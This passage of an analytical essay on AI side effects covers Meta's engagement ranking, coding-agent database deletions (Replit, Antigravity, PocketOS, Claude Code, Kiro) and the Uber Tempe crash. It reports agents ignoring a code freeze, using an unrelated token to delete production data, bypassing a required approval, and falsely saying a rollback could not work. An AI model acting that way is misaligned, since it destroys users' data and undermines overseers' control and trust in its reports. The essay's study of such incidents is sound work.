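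The First Judicial District Court of New Mexico's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites internal documents that connect Meta's design choices to its objective. A May 2020 presentation had a diagram in which fewer notifications led to fewer sessions and then to less time spent. Another, from August 2022, reported that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behaviour associated with problematic use. For 7.4%, the pattern was late-night use that was probably displacing sleep.

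The same ruling describes a second harm, closer to the broken vase. The court found that Meta's systems recommended children's accounts to adult predators when they predicted this would produce engagement. In an internal assessment from June 2019, 26% of the accounts that Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. An employee wrote in October 2020 that the "People You May Know" feature accounted for 80% of the adult–minor connections that broke Meta's rules. Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director, testified that a product built to connect people with their interests would also do so for someone whose interest was little girls.

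Some of this evidence is weaker than the exact numbers make it look. The 80% comes from one message in an internal chat, and the 26% would be more informative if we knew the share of teenagers in recommendations to ordinary adults. Together with the tests and testimony, though, the evidence makes a good case that the system helped predators find children because nobody had adequately built children's safety into the ranking.

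Judge Biedscheid wrote that the platforms' "purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", including in ways that harm teenagers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (2026). He did not order Meta to change its algorithm. He had rejected Section 230 as a defence because the state was challenging the platforms' features. But Reuters' *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* reports that he thought orders to alter the algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay could conflict with that law and with the constitutional right to free speech. He limited teenagers to 90 hours a month and restricted notifications and chatbots. PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) notes that these measures apply only in New Mexico and have no deadline. Meta has said it will appeal.

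In August a federal appeals court allowed more than 3,000 lawsuits against Meta, TikTok and other companies to continue (The Straits Times, *US court rules Meta, other tech firms must face thousands of lawsuits*, 2026). Meta also settled with nearly all US states and territories that month. CNA's *Snap settles with two teens during trial* reports that the settlements are worth up to $18 billion, $5 billion of which depends on the states reaching similar deals with other platforms. Snap settled the next Los Angeles case on 2 November. *TikTok Backs School District In MDL Trial Witness Fight* (Atkins, 2026) describes preparations for a school district's trial.

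### When a harm counts as a side effect

Not all of these harms are side effects recorded under other names, for the reasons summarised in this table.

| Case | Was the harm outside the objective? | Is there a usable baseline? | Did the company know and continue? | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's ranking | Yes: anger and falsehood | Several, which give different answers | Not clearly at first; later, in part | Side effect that became an accepted cost |
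| Sydney fares | Hardly: the fare was the output | Normal fares, perhaps with fewer cars | It knew of the general problem | Rule used in the wrong conditions |
| War-crimes videos | Yes: value as evidence | Yes: the video stays up | Yes, by 2020 | Side effect that became an accepted error |
| Instagram's adult–child recommendations | Yes: the child's safety | Yes: no recommendation | Internal warnings from 2019 | Side effect, at least until the warnings |
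| Compulsive use of Instagram | No: the aim was more use | Disputed | A jury found that Meta knew of the risk | Wrong objective |

The last two rows concern the same product. A predator's message to a child is a by-product of maximising engagement, but a teenager's scrolling until 3 a.m. is itself engagement, which Meta was trying to increase. PBS News' *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* quotes the state's lawyer, Linda Singer, as saying that the output "is meant to be engagement and time spent for kids".

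Lost sleep fits the side-effect label in one sense, because the objective was time spent and it omits sleep. But lost sleep is hard to separate from time spent, since an hour on Instagram at 3 a.m. is usually an hour of lost sleep. In the earlier example, the site could avoid 3 units of damage by giving up 1 unit of engagement. If the damage is largely the engagement itself, there is no video B that scores nearly as well and does much less damage. Adding a penalty would then amount to choosing a different objective.

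What the company knew matters because an accident in the 2016 sense has to be unexpected. But knowledge comes in degrees. Anyone who builds a moderation filter knows it will make mistakes, and if knowing that counted as accepting them, no moderation error could be a side effect.

A better test is whether the company would have changed the formula had it known the size of the harm. Facebook partly meets this test, because it removed the weight on anger. But according to the Journal, internal notes from April 2020 show that Mark Zuckerberg resisted a wider change if it would materially reduce meaningful social interactions. Much of the harm that remained after that seems to be harm the company had decided to accept. Because the formula had changed little, a coder would have to establish when the company knew about the harm as well as when the harm occurred, which usually requires leaked or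 subpoenaed documents.

Another obstacle is the lack of a baseline, without which researchers can't tell whether a harm is a side effect. The New Mexico court noted that genes, family, poverty and violence also affect young people's mental health. It still found Meta's platforms a "significant contributing cause" of the state's crisis, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico court orders Meta to establish $567 million fund*. A court can assign responsibility on that basis, but a researcher counting or measuring side effects needs to know how much of the harm would have happened anyway.

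### Externalities and design errors

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction, such as the neighbours of a factory that pollutes the air. Amodei and colleagues called avoiding side effects a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, since nobody needs to prevent a side effect that everyone likes. Biedscheid made the same comparison in his ruling, likening Meta to a factory and the harm to children to its pollution (Moon, 2026, *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico*).

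On this view, the system may be working as its owner wants. The owner ignores the damage because it falls on others, and the remedy is to make the owner pay for it. In effect, the law sets k. In the two-video example, the site switches to B once each unit of damage costs it more than one third of a unit of engagement. If a court charges 1 for each unit of damage but only one victim in five wins, the expected cost is 0.2 per unit and A remains more profitable.

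The design-error view assumes an engineer who wanted a clean office and would regret breaking the vase, so the remedy is better information and a better objective. This view fits the removal of war-crimes videos in 2017 fairly well, since YouTube gained nothing from losing evidence. It also fits the case of Facebook's angry reactions, where the company could reduce the damage without losing activity. Charging a company for damage helps little if its engineers don't know the damage exists.

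The externality view fits the later conduct of Facebook and Meta better, but not fully. Factory smoke harms people other than the factory's customers, whereas the teenagers harmed on Instagram are users of the product. In its case, New Mexico emphasised the burden on families, schools, hospitals and the police. Meta replied that it had not interfered with any public right, such as access to clean air or water. In the Los Angeles case, which concerned harm to a user, the jury found negligent design. Similar features of the same product can therefore be recorded in law as a nuisance or as negligence, depending on who sues.

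The two views lead to different counts of AI accidents. Treating side effects as externalities would include harm that a company foresaw and left others to bear, while the 2016 definition would exclude it, and so would probably exclude some of the largest harms in these trials. The narrower count seems right for judging whether the 2016 problem occurs, but it does not measure all the harm that incomplete objectives cause.

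### Why slow harm seldom becomes a dated incident

Unlike the surge in Sydney, most harm from recommendation systems has no specific date, place or list of people affected. Suppose 200,000 teenagers use a platform, roughly Instagram's monthly number in New Mexico, and it raises the share who become depressed in a given year from 10% to 11%. That would be 2,000 extra cases out of 22,000. If nothing distinguishes the extra cases from the others, the chance that the platform caused any particular one is 1 in 11. An editor looking at a single case would therefore reasonably decline to record an AI incident.

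The 2,000 cases are visible only in statistics, and may not stand out even there. The First Judicial District Court of New Mexico noted that major depressive episodes among the state's young people more than doubled between 2013–14 and 2022–23. In both the state and the country, the rate rose fairly steadily from 2009, except for a sharper increase around the pandemic. A steady rise doesn't give an incident a date, and it is hard to separate from everything else that changed over those years.

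In practice, editors can often take the missing date from a lawsuit. New Mexico filed its complaint on 5 December 2023, which gives an editor an event to record, although the internal documents go back to 2019. A lawsuit also determines how many events there seem to be. The New Mexico case could be one incident in a database, or 75,000 if an editor counted each violation the jury found. To count violations, jurors were told to determine how many people under 18 had used the platform because they were not properly informed of the risks, or would not have used it if they had been, rather than how many children were injured.

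The internal evidence that would identify a side effect often becomes public only if a case reaches trial. *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that a settlement can keep executives from testifying and internal documents out of public view. *Meta's 'Privilege Abuse' Warrants Sanctions, MDL Judge Told* (Clough, 2026) reports an allegation in the federal litigation that Meta improperly withheld tens of thousands of documents until a court ordered a review. When a company settles early, an editor may have little more than the complaint and the settlement amount, which are unlikely to show what the ranking formula left out.

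## Destructive actions by coding and computer-use agents

Coding agents write and run software, and computer-use agents operate files and programs on someone's machine. When these agents delete data, the harm is much easier to study than harm from a recommendation system. A log usually records when the command ran, the owner notices within hours, and the baseline is simple because the data would still be there without the command. If negative side effects are common among these agents, deletions are a good place to look for them.

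### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, a company founder, was building an application with Replit's coding agent, which could run commands on the production database, where the real records were stored. Lemkin had put the project under a freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything. Wang and colleagues recount that the agent ran destructive commands anyway and deleted the database. It then reported having done so "without permission during an active code and action freeze".

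Lemkin wrote at the time that the agent had told him a rollback to an earlier state could not restore the data. He tried one and it worked.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) classes the agent as semi-autonomous. The agent issued several consequential commands without approval for each one, but within a coding task the user had delegated.

### Google Antigravity, 2025

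Google's coding tool Antigravity has an agent that can run commands on the user's computer. One user asked it to clear a single project's cache, which holds temporary files that a program can rebuild. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent's command erased an entire drive partition. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data largely failed.

Users of Google's developer forum have described similar losses. One user, Saw_Moe, reported losing a week's work when an agent trying to remove one conflicting folder deleted a web application's whole directory. The agent's output identified the command as "rd /s /q", which tells Windows to delete a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. Another post, *CRITICAL BUG*, describes the loss of a user's personal folders on the C: drive. Both are unverified reports by individual users, although Google's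 staff apologised to Saw_Moe and passed the case to an internal team.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, Cursor's coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

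The agent encountered mismatched login credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It looked for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway a single command to delete the volume, which held the production database. Railway's API did not ask for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

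The most recent backup that Crane could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Crane and Railway agree that a token made for a minor job could destroy production data, and disagree mainly about whether Crane could have avoided it. Crane says he created the token to add and remove web domains and had no idea it could also delete volumes. He also says Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab, who gives Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the token had access to the whole account, the broadest of several levels, and that a narrower one was available. But he concedes that Railway's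 process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required.

Later retellings are less reliable. Smith (2026) writes in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent found a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, but Crane and Abdelwahab both reproduce the command, which went to Railway's servers with a Railway token.

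The recorded loss also depends on when the source was written. Crane wrote his post about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. On Sunday evening, Railway's chief executive restored everything within an hour from internal emergency backups, according to ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Αδιανόητο* (2026), a Greek newspaper report. Abdelwahab confirms that the customer has all its data back. Someone recording the incident from Crane's post alone would list a loss of three months of bookings, although the main harm was a weekend of disruption and emergency work.

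### Claude Code, September 2026

The most recent of the four cases has the weakest evidence. It comes from one developer's Reddit post, since deleted, and from press articles based on that post. The figures are consistent with one another, but this does not confirm that the account is true.

The developer, apparently called Craig, used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to repair software that analysed historical stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *I broke something*, he told it to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the 11 repair jobs went well. The eleventh required a new test copy of the project, called a "mirror".

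TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* explains that the agent wrote its own script to clear out the old mirror because an existing script could not refresh it in place. The mirror contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions. A junction looks like an ordinary Windows folder but points to another location, in this case the live project. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* reports that the script was supposed to avoid following symbolic links, a similar kind of pointer, but junctions are not symbolic links. The script followed the junctions and deleted what it found in the live project.

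The script removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds. It was meant to delete only 7,332 of them, and the other 48,218 were live. It also destroyed most of the project's local Git data, the version history from which a developer would normally restore lost work. Git's index still listed 7,221 file paths, but Git no longer had their contents. The developer had no remote copy and admitted that he had not been properly using GitHub, an online host for Git projects. The articles report no recovery.

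### Side effect, broken ban or mistaken command

A negative side effect is defined as damage to something the instruction left out. Taken literally, this definition covers the Antigravity and PocketOS incidents because, as far as the accounts show, neither user had mentioned the rest of the drive or the production volume in the task. It excludes the Replit incident and the incident involving the 48,218 files because both users had said what they wanted left alone.

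The label would then depend on how careful the user had been, which is odd. If Craig had forgotten to protect his live files, the same script would have deleted them in the same 103 seconds, and the loss would have counted as a side effect.

Asking why the agent ran the command is more useful. If the agent would not have run it knowing exactly what it would do, the agent made a mistake. If the agent would have run it anyway, but a clear instruction to spare the data would have stopped it, the damage is a side effect, like the broken vase. If the agent already had such an instruction and knowingly went ahead, it broke a ban.

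| Case | Had the user asked for the data to be left alone? | Did the agent mistake what the command would do? | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Yes, through the freeze | Unclear | Broken ban |
| Antigravity | Not as far as is known | Probably | Mistaken command |
| PocketOS | Only through general rules against destructive commands | Yes, by the agent's account | Side effect made much worse by a mistake |
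| Claude Code | Yes | Yes | Mistaken command, against the user's instructions |

The Antigravity incident fits the literal definition of a side effect but is a poor match for the vase example. Breaking the vase saves the robot time, whereas erasing a whole drive does not help clear one project's cache. The most likely explanation is that the command deleted more than the agent expected.

The PocketOS incident has elements of all three. Nobody had asked the agent to delete a volume, but it did so as a shortcut to fixing a login problem, much as the robot takes the shorter route through the vase. It destroyed the production database by mistake. In the explanation that Crane quotes, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, the test environment. If that had been true, PocketOS would have lost some test data, and probably nobody outside the company would have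 heard about it.

The rule against destructive commands is less clear than Crane suggests. As the agent quoted it, the rule prohibits destructive *git* commands unless the user explicitly requests them. Deleting a Railway volume doesn't involve Git, so the rule's wording doesn't cover it, although its purpose plainly does. Crane says his own project rules also applied, but he doesn't quote them.

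This explanation is weak evidence, like the gym agent's account of its own action, but it fits the circumstances, because the task was in staging and wiping the production database would not have helped with it. The Replit agent's admission that it had no permission shows that the freeze existed, but not what the agent expected the commands to do.

### What a side-effect penalty could have prevented

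The penalties in the previous section subtract weighted damage, k × d, from the reward, but an agent choosing an action can only subtract the damage it expects. As an invented example, suppose deleting a volume earns a reward of 5 because it completes the task, losing the production data counts as damage of 1,000, and k is 1.

| Agent's estimate of the chance that the volume is in production | Expected penalty | Reward after penalty | Result |
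|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | −5 | Leaves the volume alone |
| 0.1% | 1 | 4 | Deletes it |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | Deletes it |

Raising k to 10 would stop the deletion in the middle row, where the expected penalty becomes 10, but no value of k would stop it in the last row, because the agent wrongly estimates the risk as zero. A penalty can therefore make an agent cautious only if the agent thinks harm is possible. The script that followed the junctions seems to belong in the last row, since the agent that wrote it had tried to prevent it from following links and presumably thought it had succeeded.

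A case from August 2026 shows the same limit. Sebastien Guillemot, a developer, asked Claude to write a script to clean up temporary files left by agents. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, Claude then tested whether the script would refuse to delete dangerous targets, including his home directory. The check correctly flagged the directory, but the test's cleanup step then deleted it because the code used the same variable name for the dangerous target and the files to clear away. Guillemot recovered most of the data from Git, session logs and other sources. The objective did not omit the home directory, since protecting it was the purpose of the test.

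An outage at Amazon is the closest match to the vase example among the incidents Wang and colleagues describe. In December 2025 an engineer's coding agent, Kiro, was assigned to fix a bug and chose to delete and recreate the environment, which took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Nothing in their account suggests that Kiro was mistaken about which environment it was deleting. Recreating an environment can be a reasonable way to fix a bug, but here it harmed customers whom the task presumably did not mention. Kiro had also bypassed a required second approval, so the case involves human supervision as well.

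These failures need different remedies. A better objective helps with side effects, but a user whose agent ignores a freeze needs a control outside the agent because, as Crane writes, the rules in a system prompt are "advisory, not enforcing". For mistaken commands, the most useful protection is probably a way to undo them.

Railway already gave users 48 hours to reverse a volume deletion made through its dashboard, but deletions through the API took effect at once. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour period to the API. By the relative reachability measure, a deletion does little damage while the user can still reverse it. The change would help whether the deletion was a side effect, a violation of a ban or a mistake, provided somebody noticed within 48 hours.

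If Crane had been able to undo the deletion within a minute, he would have had much less to write about, although the agent would have behaved the same way. As hosting companies add undo functions, incident databases could receive fewer cases even if agents keep making equally bad choices.

### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues built their registry because general databases rarely record how an agent's permissions, tools and actions combined to cause a failure. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures, academic work, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026.

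Each record needs a source and an exact quotation that supports it. One curator assigned or settled the labels, and a second person, who could see those labels, then checked all 487 records. The check therefore does not measure whether two people working independently would agree, and Kumar and colleagues report no agreement statistics.

They separate realised harm, in which a real party suffered a consequence, from a demonstration that harm was possible:

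| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability found and responsibly disclosed | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

The 92 failures without an adversary are the relevant group, because nobody attacked Replit or PocketOS. But only 38 of them involve a generative AI system that itself took the action, and 34 of those caused harm. Another 44 match the registry's count of autonomous physical machines that don't use generative AI, and 43 of those caused harm. In the remaining 10, the agent did not itself take the harmful action, for example because a person acted on its output.

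The number of deletions like the one at PocketOS is therefore at most 38 and probably much lower, since the group also includes agents that published things without being told to. Kumar and colleagues list destructive commands as one of the mechanisms but don't count them separately.

Of the 92 failures, 87 (95%) caused harm, but this does not show that failing agents nearly always cause harm, because people seldom publicise harmless failures. Suppose agents fail 10,000 times and cause harm in 100 of those cases. If half the harmful failures but only 3 of the 9,900 harmless ones become public, a registry would contain 53 records, 94% of them involving harm, even though only 1% of all the failures caused harm.

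The same problem affects the registry's figures on autonomy and harm. Among generative systems that took the action themselves, the share of records with realised harm is 8% for assistants, 8% for agents that need approval, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. This doesn't show that autonomy makes agents more harmful, because most records for the less autonomous systems are vulnerabilities and demonstrations, which almost never involve harm. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted the full catalogue to give each group the same mix of sources, the shares became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%. These figures are also uncertain, because there are very few records of actual failures or attacks for agents that need approval.

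A few prolific publishers also influence the totals. For the same set of generative systems, the overall share with realised harm rises from 24% to 31% without the website that supplied the most records, and to 40% without the ten largest sources.

Kumar and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest. They work for Anaconda, which sells products for securing agents and so benefits if agents look dangerous. This could have influenced the curator's many judgements about what to include. However, Kumar and colleagues repeatedly warn against using their counts as failure rates, although presenting them that way would have helped to sell the products. Readers can also check the sources and quotations behind individual records.

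### 261 boundary violations

Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University searched 2,249 records from AIAAIC and 1,505 from the AI Incident Database for agents, using product names, an "agentic" tag and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They excluded 255 that did not involve a real agent, caused no actual harm or did not arise from an interaction with people, which left 695.

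They also estimated how many relevant incidents the search had missed. In a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records it had not picked up, 23 belonged in the study. That proportion implies about 230 missing incidents in total, or roughly 150 to 330 allowing for sampling error. The 695 are therefore probably about three quarters of the relevant incidents in the two databases.

The researchers could give each incident several of 12 failure labels. Two of them independently coded 139 incidents, agreed well beyond chance, and then split the rest. They also recorded whether autonomy was low, with a person involved in each of the agent's contributions, or high, with the agent acting on its own between points of human involvement.

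"Boundary violation" was the most common label, with 261 incidents. It applies when an agent reaches further or does more than the user understood they had delegated. Of these incidents, 170 were at low autonomy and 91 at high autonomy.

The label covers much more than side effects. In a high-autonomy case, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. In a low-autonomy case, a student asked an image tool to make her portrait look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. Neither case closely resembles the vase example, because the problem was what the agent delivered, not damage it did along the way. The label can also cover cases where an agent did something it had been forbidden to do. It probably includes most of the side effects among the 695 incidents, so 261 is better treated as a rough ceiling on their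 number than as an estimate.

High-autonomy cases make up about a third of both the boundary violations and all the incidents, so the split by autonomy is not very informative. The boundary-violation label applies to 37.5% of low-autonomy incidents (170 of 453) and 37.6% of high-autonomy ones (91 of 242). These similar rates don't show that autonomy makes no difference, because the two groups involve different products and largely different years. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion from the sizes of their counts.

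Deletions show more clearly how autonomy can matter. When a chatbot suggests the wrong command, the user has a chance to notice the mistake before running it. At PocketOS, no person checked the agent's action until after it had deleted the volume.

### Why neither dataset gives a rate or a trend

The number of recorded deletions depends on how much people use agents, how often agents go wrong and how many of the failures become public. All three can change at once. An invented example shows what that does to the count:

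| | Agent tasks | Deletions per million tasks | Deletions | Share that enters a database | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 million | 10 | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Year 2, same press interest | 100 million | 4 | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| Year 2, less press interest | 100 million | 4 | 400 | 1% | 4 |

Agents become safer per task in year 2, but total deletions still quadruple. The number of records also quadruples if journalists stay interested, but falls slightly if they lose interest, even though the agents are the same in both rows. Someone who saw only the number of records could therefore conclude either that agents were becoming more dangerous or that the problem was going away.

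Press interest varies. Crane's post had 6 million views within a few days, according to NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database*, and he had asked journalists to contact him. The case had a founder willing to give his name, stranded customers and an agent that produced what Crane called a written confession. PocketOS is an American company, but the story also reached Australia, where the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age, covered it in *Gone in 9 seconds*.

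Reports of similar losses can remain on a company's support pages. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user of OpenAI's forum reported losing about 240 GB of data, including much of a Downloads folder, after asking the coding agent Codex to move some source code to another drive. In the blog post *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days*, the developer yurukusa counted three separate reports on Claude Code's issue tracker between 25 April and 8 May 2026. The first came the day after the PocketOS deletion, so the publicity may have prompted some users to report losses they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

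Such posts suggest that the databases miss many deletions, but they can't be used to estimate a rate either, because users whose agents delete the right folder have no reason to visit a support forum. It is also unclear how often the user gave the wrong instruction and how many posts an investigation would confirm.

A good denominator for an incident rate would be the number of delete commands that agents ran on important data, and it would have to come from the companies. A count of users is not enough, because many people never give an agent permission to delete anything. Cursor's published count of daily requests covers only suggested edits, and Abdelwahab's post doesn't give the number of deletions that agents request through Railway's API.

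Railway could use its 48-hour window to roughly estimate the rate of unwanted deletions by agents. If the company can tell agents' requests from other programs' requests, it could divide the number of agent deletions that customers reverse by the total number of agent deletions. The result would include reversals by people who changed their minds and miss losses that nobody noticed in time. But it would count the near misses that both datasets mostly leave out, and would not depend on whether a founder's post attracted millions of readers.

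## Failures of human supervision recorded as human error

Nobody at PocketOS had a chance to stop the coding agent, because it deleted the database in nine seconds. Many other AI systems have a person assigned to watch them and step in. If that person misses a failure and someone gets hurt, accident reports or company statements often list the cause as human error. That may be accurate, but it doesn't show whether anyone could have done the job well, so it can hide a failure of human supervision in operation.

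### Why people supervise reliable systems badly

People get worse at noticing rare events the longer they watch for them. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move round a blank clock face in equal steps and report whenever it jumped two steps at once. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

Trust makes the problem worse, because people with other things to do evidently pay less attention to a system that behaves predictably. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers flew a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system dealt with engine faults. They also had to catch any faults the system missed. They caught about a third of these when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it switched between high and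 low every ten minutes. When watching for faults was their only task, they caught nearly all of them.

After a fatal crash in 2018, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reviewed decades of research on automation complacency, the lapse in attention that occurs when people monitor automation. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), people are consistently very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and they get worse as failures become rarer.

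A supervisor who looks up also often has little time to work out what is happening, decide what to do and do it. At 45 mph, for example, a car travels 66 feet every second.

Better automation can still be safer overall, as an invented example shows:

| | Failures in 100,000 hours | Share that supervisors miss | Failures caught | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable system | 1,000 | 5% | 950 | 50 |
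| Reliable system | 20 | 80% | 4 | 16 |

The reliable system has fewer accidents even though its supervisors miss most of its failures. With either system, every accident involves a supervisor who missed a failure. The 954 failures that supervisors caught did no harm, so few of them would enter an incident database. Someone who read only the 66 accident records might well conclude that supervisors are careless.

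### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame can fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew then stalled the aircraft. Public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes, although years of automated flight had given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

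An example like this shows that the pattern can occur, but not how often. It is also hard to show that a person was blamed too much without knowing how much control they had. Blame and control are unusually easy to compare in the NTSB's investigation of a crash in Tempe, Arizona, because cameras and computers recorded both the vehicle and the person supervising it.

### What happened in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber was testing a Volvo fitted with its experimental driving system, with Rafaela Vasquez, the vehicle operator, in the driver's seat. The car was going about 44 mph when Elaine Herzberg, 49, began to cross the road away from a crosswalk, pushing a bicycle. The car hit and killed her.

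| Seconds before impact | Uber's driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the system classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser sensor, detects an unknown object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
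| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | It predicts a collision and holds off braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | It sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer |

The system detected Herzberg early enough but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was moving steadily towards the car's path. Its design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber knew people did this, since it trained its operators to look out for them.

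Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the system gave no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gently, even though hard braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

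Vasquez was therefore the main safeguard in an emergency, and she wasn't watching the road. During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the tablet connected to the driving system, but the tablet's data showed no such activity.

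The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. Such a driver would probably have avoided her or at least hit her at a lower speed. If anything, the estimate seems low, because it subtracts the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time it would have taken to reach Herzberg at its normal speed. A braking car covers less ground in 2.1 seconds than one that maintains its speed.

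About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. If the system had alerted her when it first predicted the collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, a three-second response would have been too slow, so she needed to be watching the road already.

### Other ways to prevent the crash

Vasquez could have saved Herzberg by paying attention, but so could the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, its braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

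A manufacturer's simulation with ideal sensors is likely to overstate how well its product performs. However, Thatcham Research, a British test centre, reproduced the crash with a dummy and a standard Volvo of the same model. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

According to Fortune (2019), Uber ran another simulation with a newer version of its software and found that the car would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The new version kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and it allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

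Uber had also removed a second person from its test cars in autumn 2017. Until then, one operator had watched the road while another, in the passenger seat, noted unusual events on a laptop. After Uber installed a simpler tablet, one person did both jobs, which let the company put more cars on the road. Fortune reports that other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. A colleague in the passenger seat could have spotted Herzberg and would have made it harder for Vasquez to watch television.

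An attentive operator, Volvo's brakes or better software might each have prevented the crash, so calling it "human error" singles out one of several contributing factors. A coder using CSETv0 could reasonably classify it as a failure of robustness, specification, assurance (inadequate monitoring or control) or all three.

### The official cause

The NTSB gave the probable cause as "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and her failure to monitor the driving system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also attributed three contributing failures to Uber's "inadequate safety culture": inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and too little protection against automation complacency. Other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona's transport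 department did not oversee testing sufficiently.

Raji and Dobbe incorrectly write that the NTSB declared Uber's inadequate safety culture the official cause of the crash. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor as the probable cause and described the safety culture as the source of the contributing factors. Raji and Dobbe also incorrectly write that Uber's managers could notify operators when they saw a need to react. The managers could only review recordings afterwards, and Uber installed real-time monitoring after the crash.

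Their version does reflect the investigation's emphasis. Of the NTSB's 19 findings, only two mainly concern Vasquez's conduct, while more than half concern Uber's design, safeguards or management. None of its six recommendations is about how operators should behave. In one of the two findings on Vasquez, the NTSB also calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which makes it partly a predictable result of the job.

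A coder who copies the sentence headed "probable cause" will record operator error, while one who relies on Raji and Dobbe will record a company failure, even though both are using summaries of the same investigation. If the database has only one field for the cause, the coder has to make a choice that the NTSB largely avoided by naming several factors. The agency also states that it doesn't assign fault or blame, but a reader could easily mistake a probable cause for a finding of fault.

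Broader statistics lose even more of this detail. In Senate testimony that discussed the Tempe crash, the NTSB linked the large majority of the 36,560 deaths on US roads in 2018 directly to human error, such as distraction. That description covers both a distracted driver of an ordinary car and Vasquez, who was supervising a car that was supposed to drive itself.

### The prosecution of Vasquez

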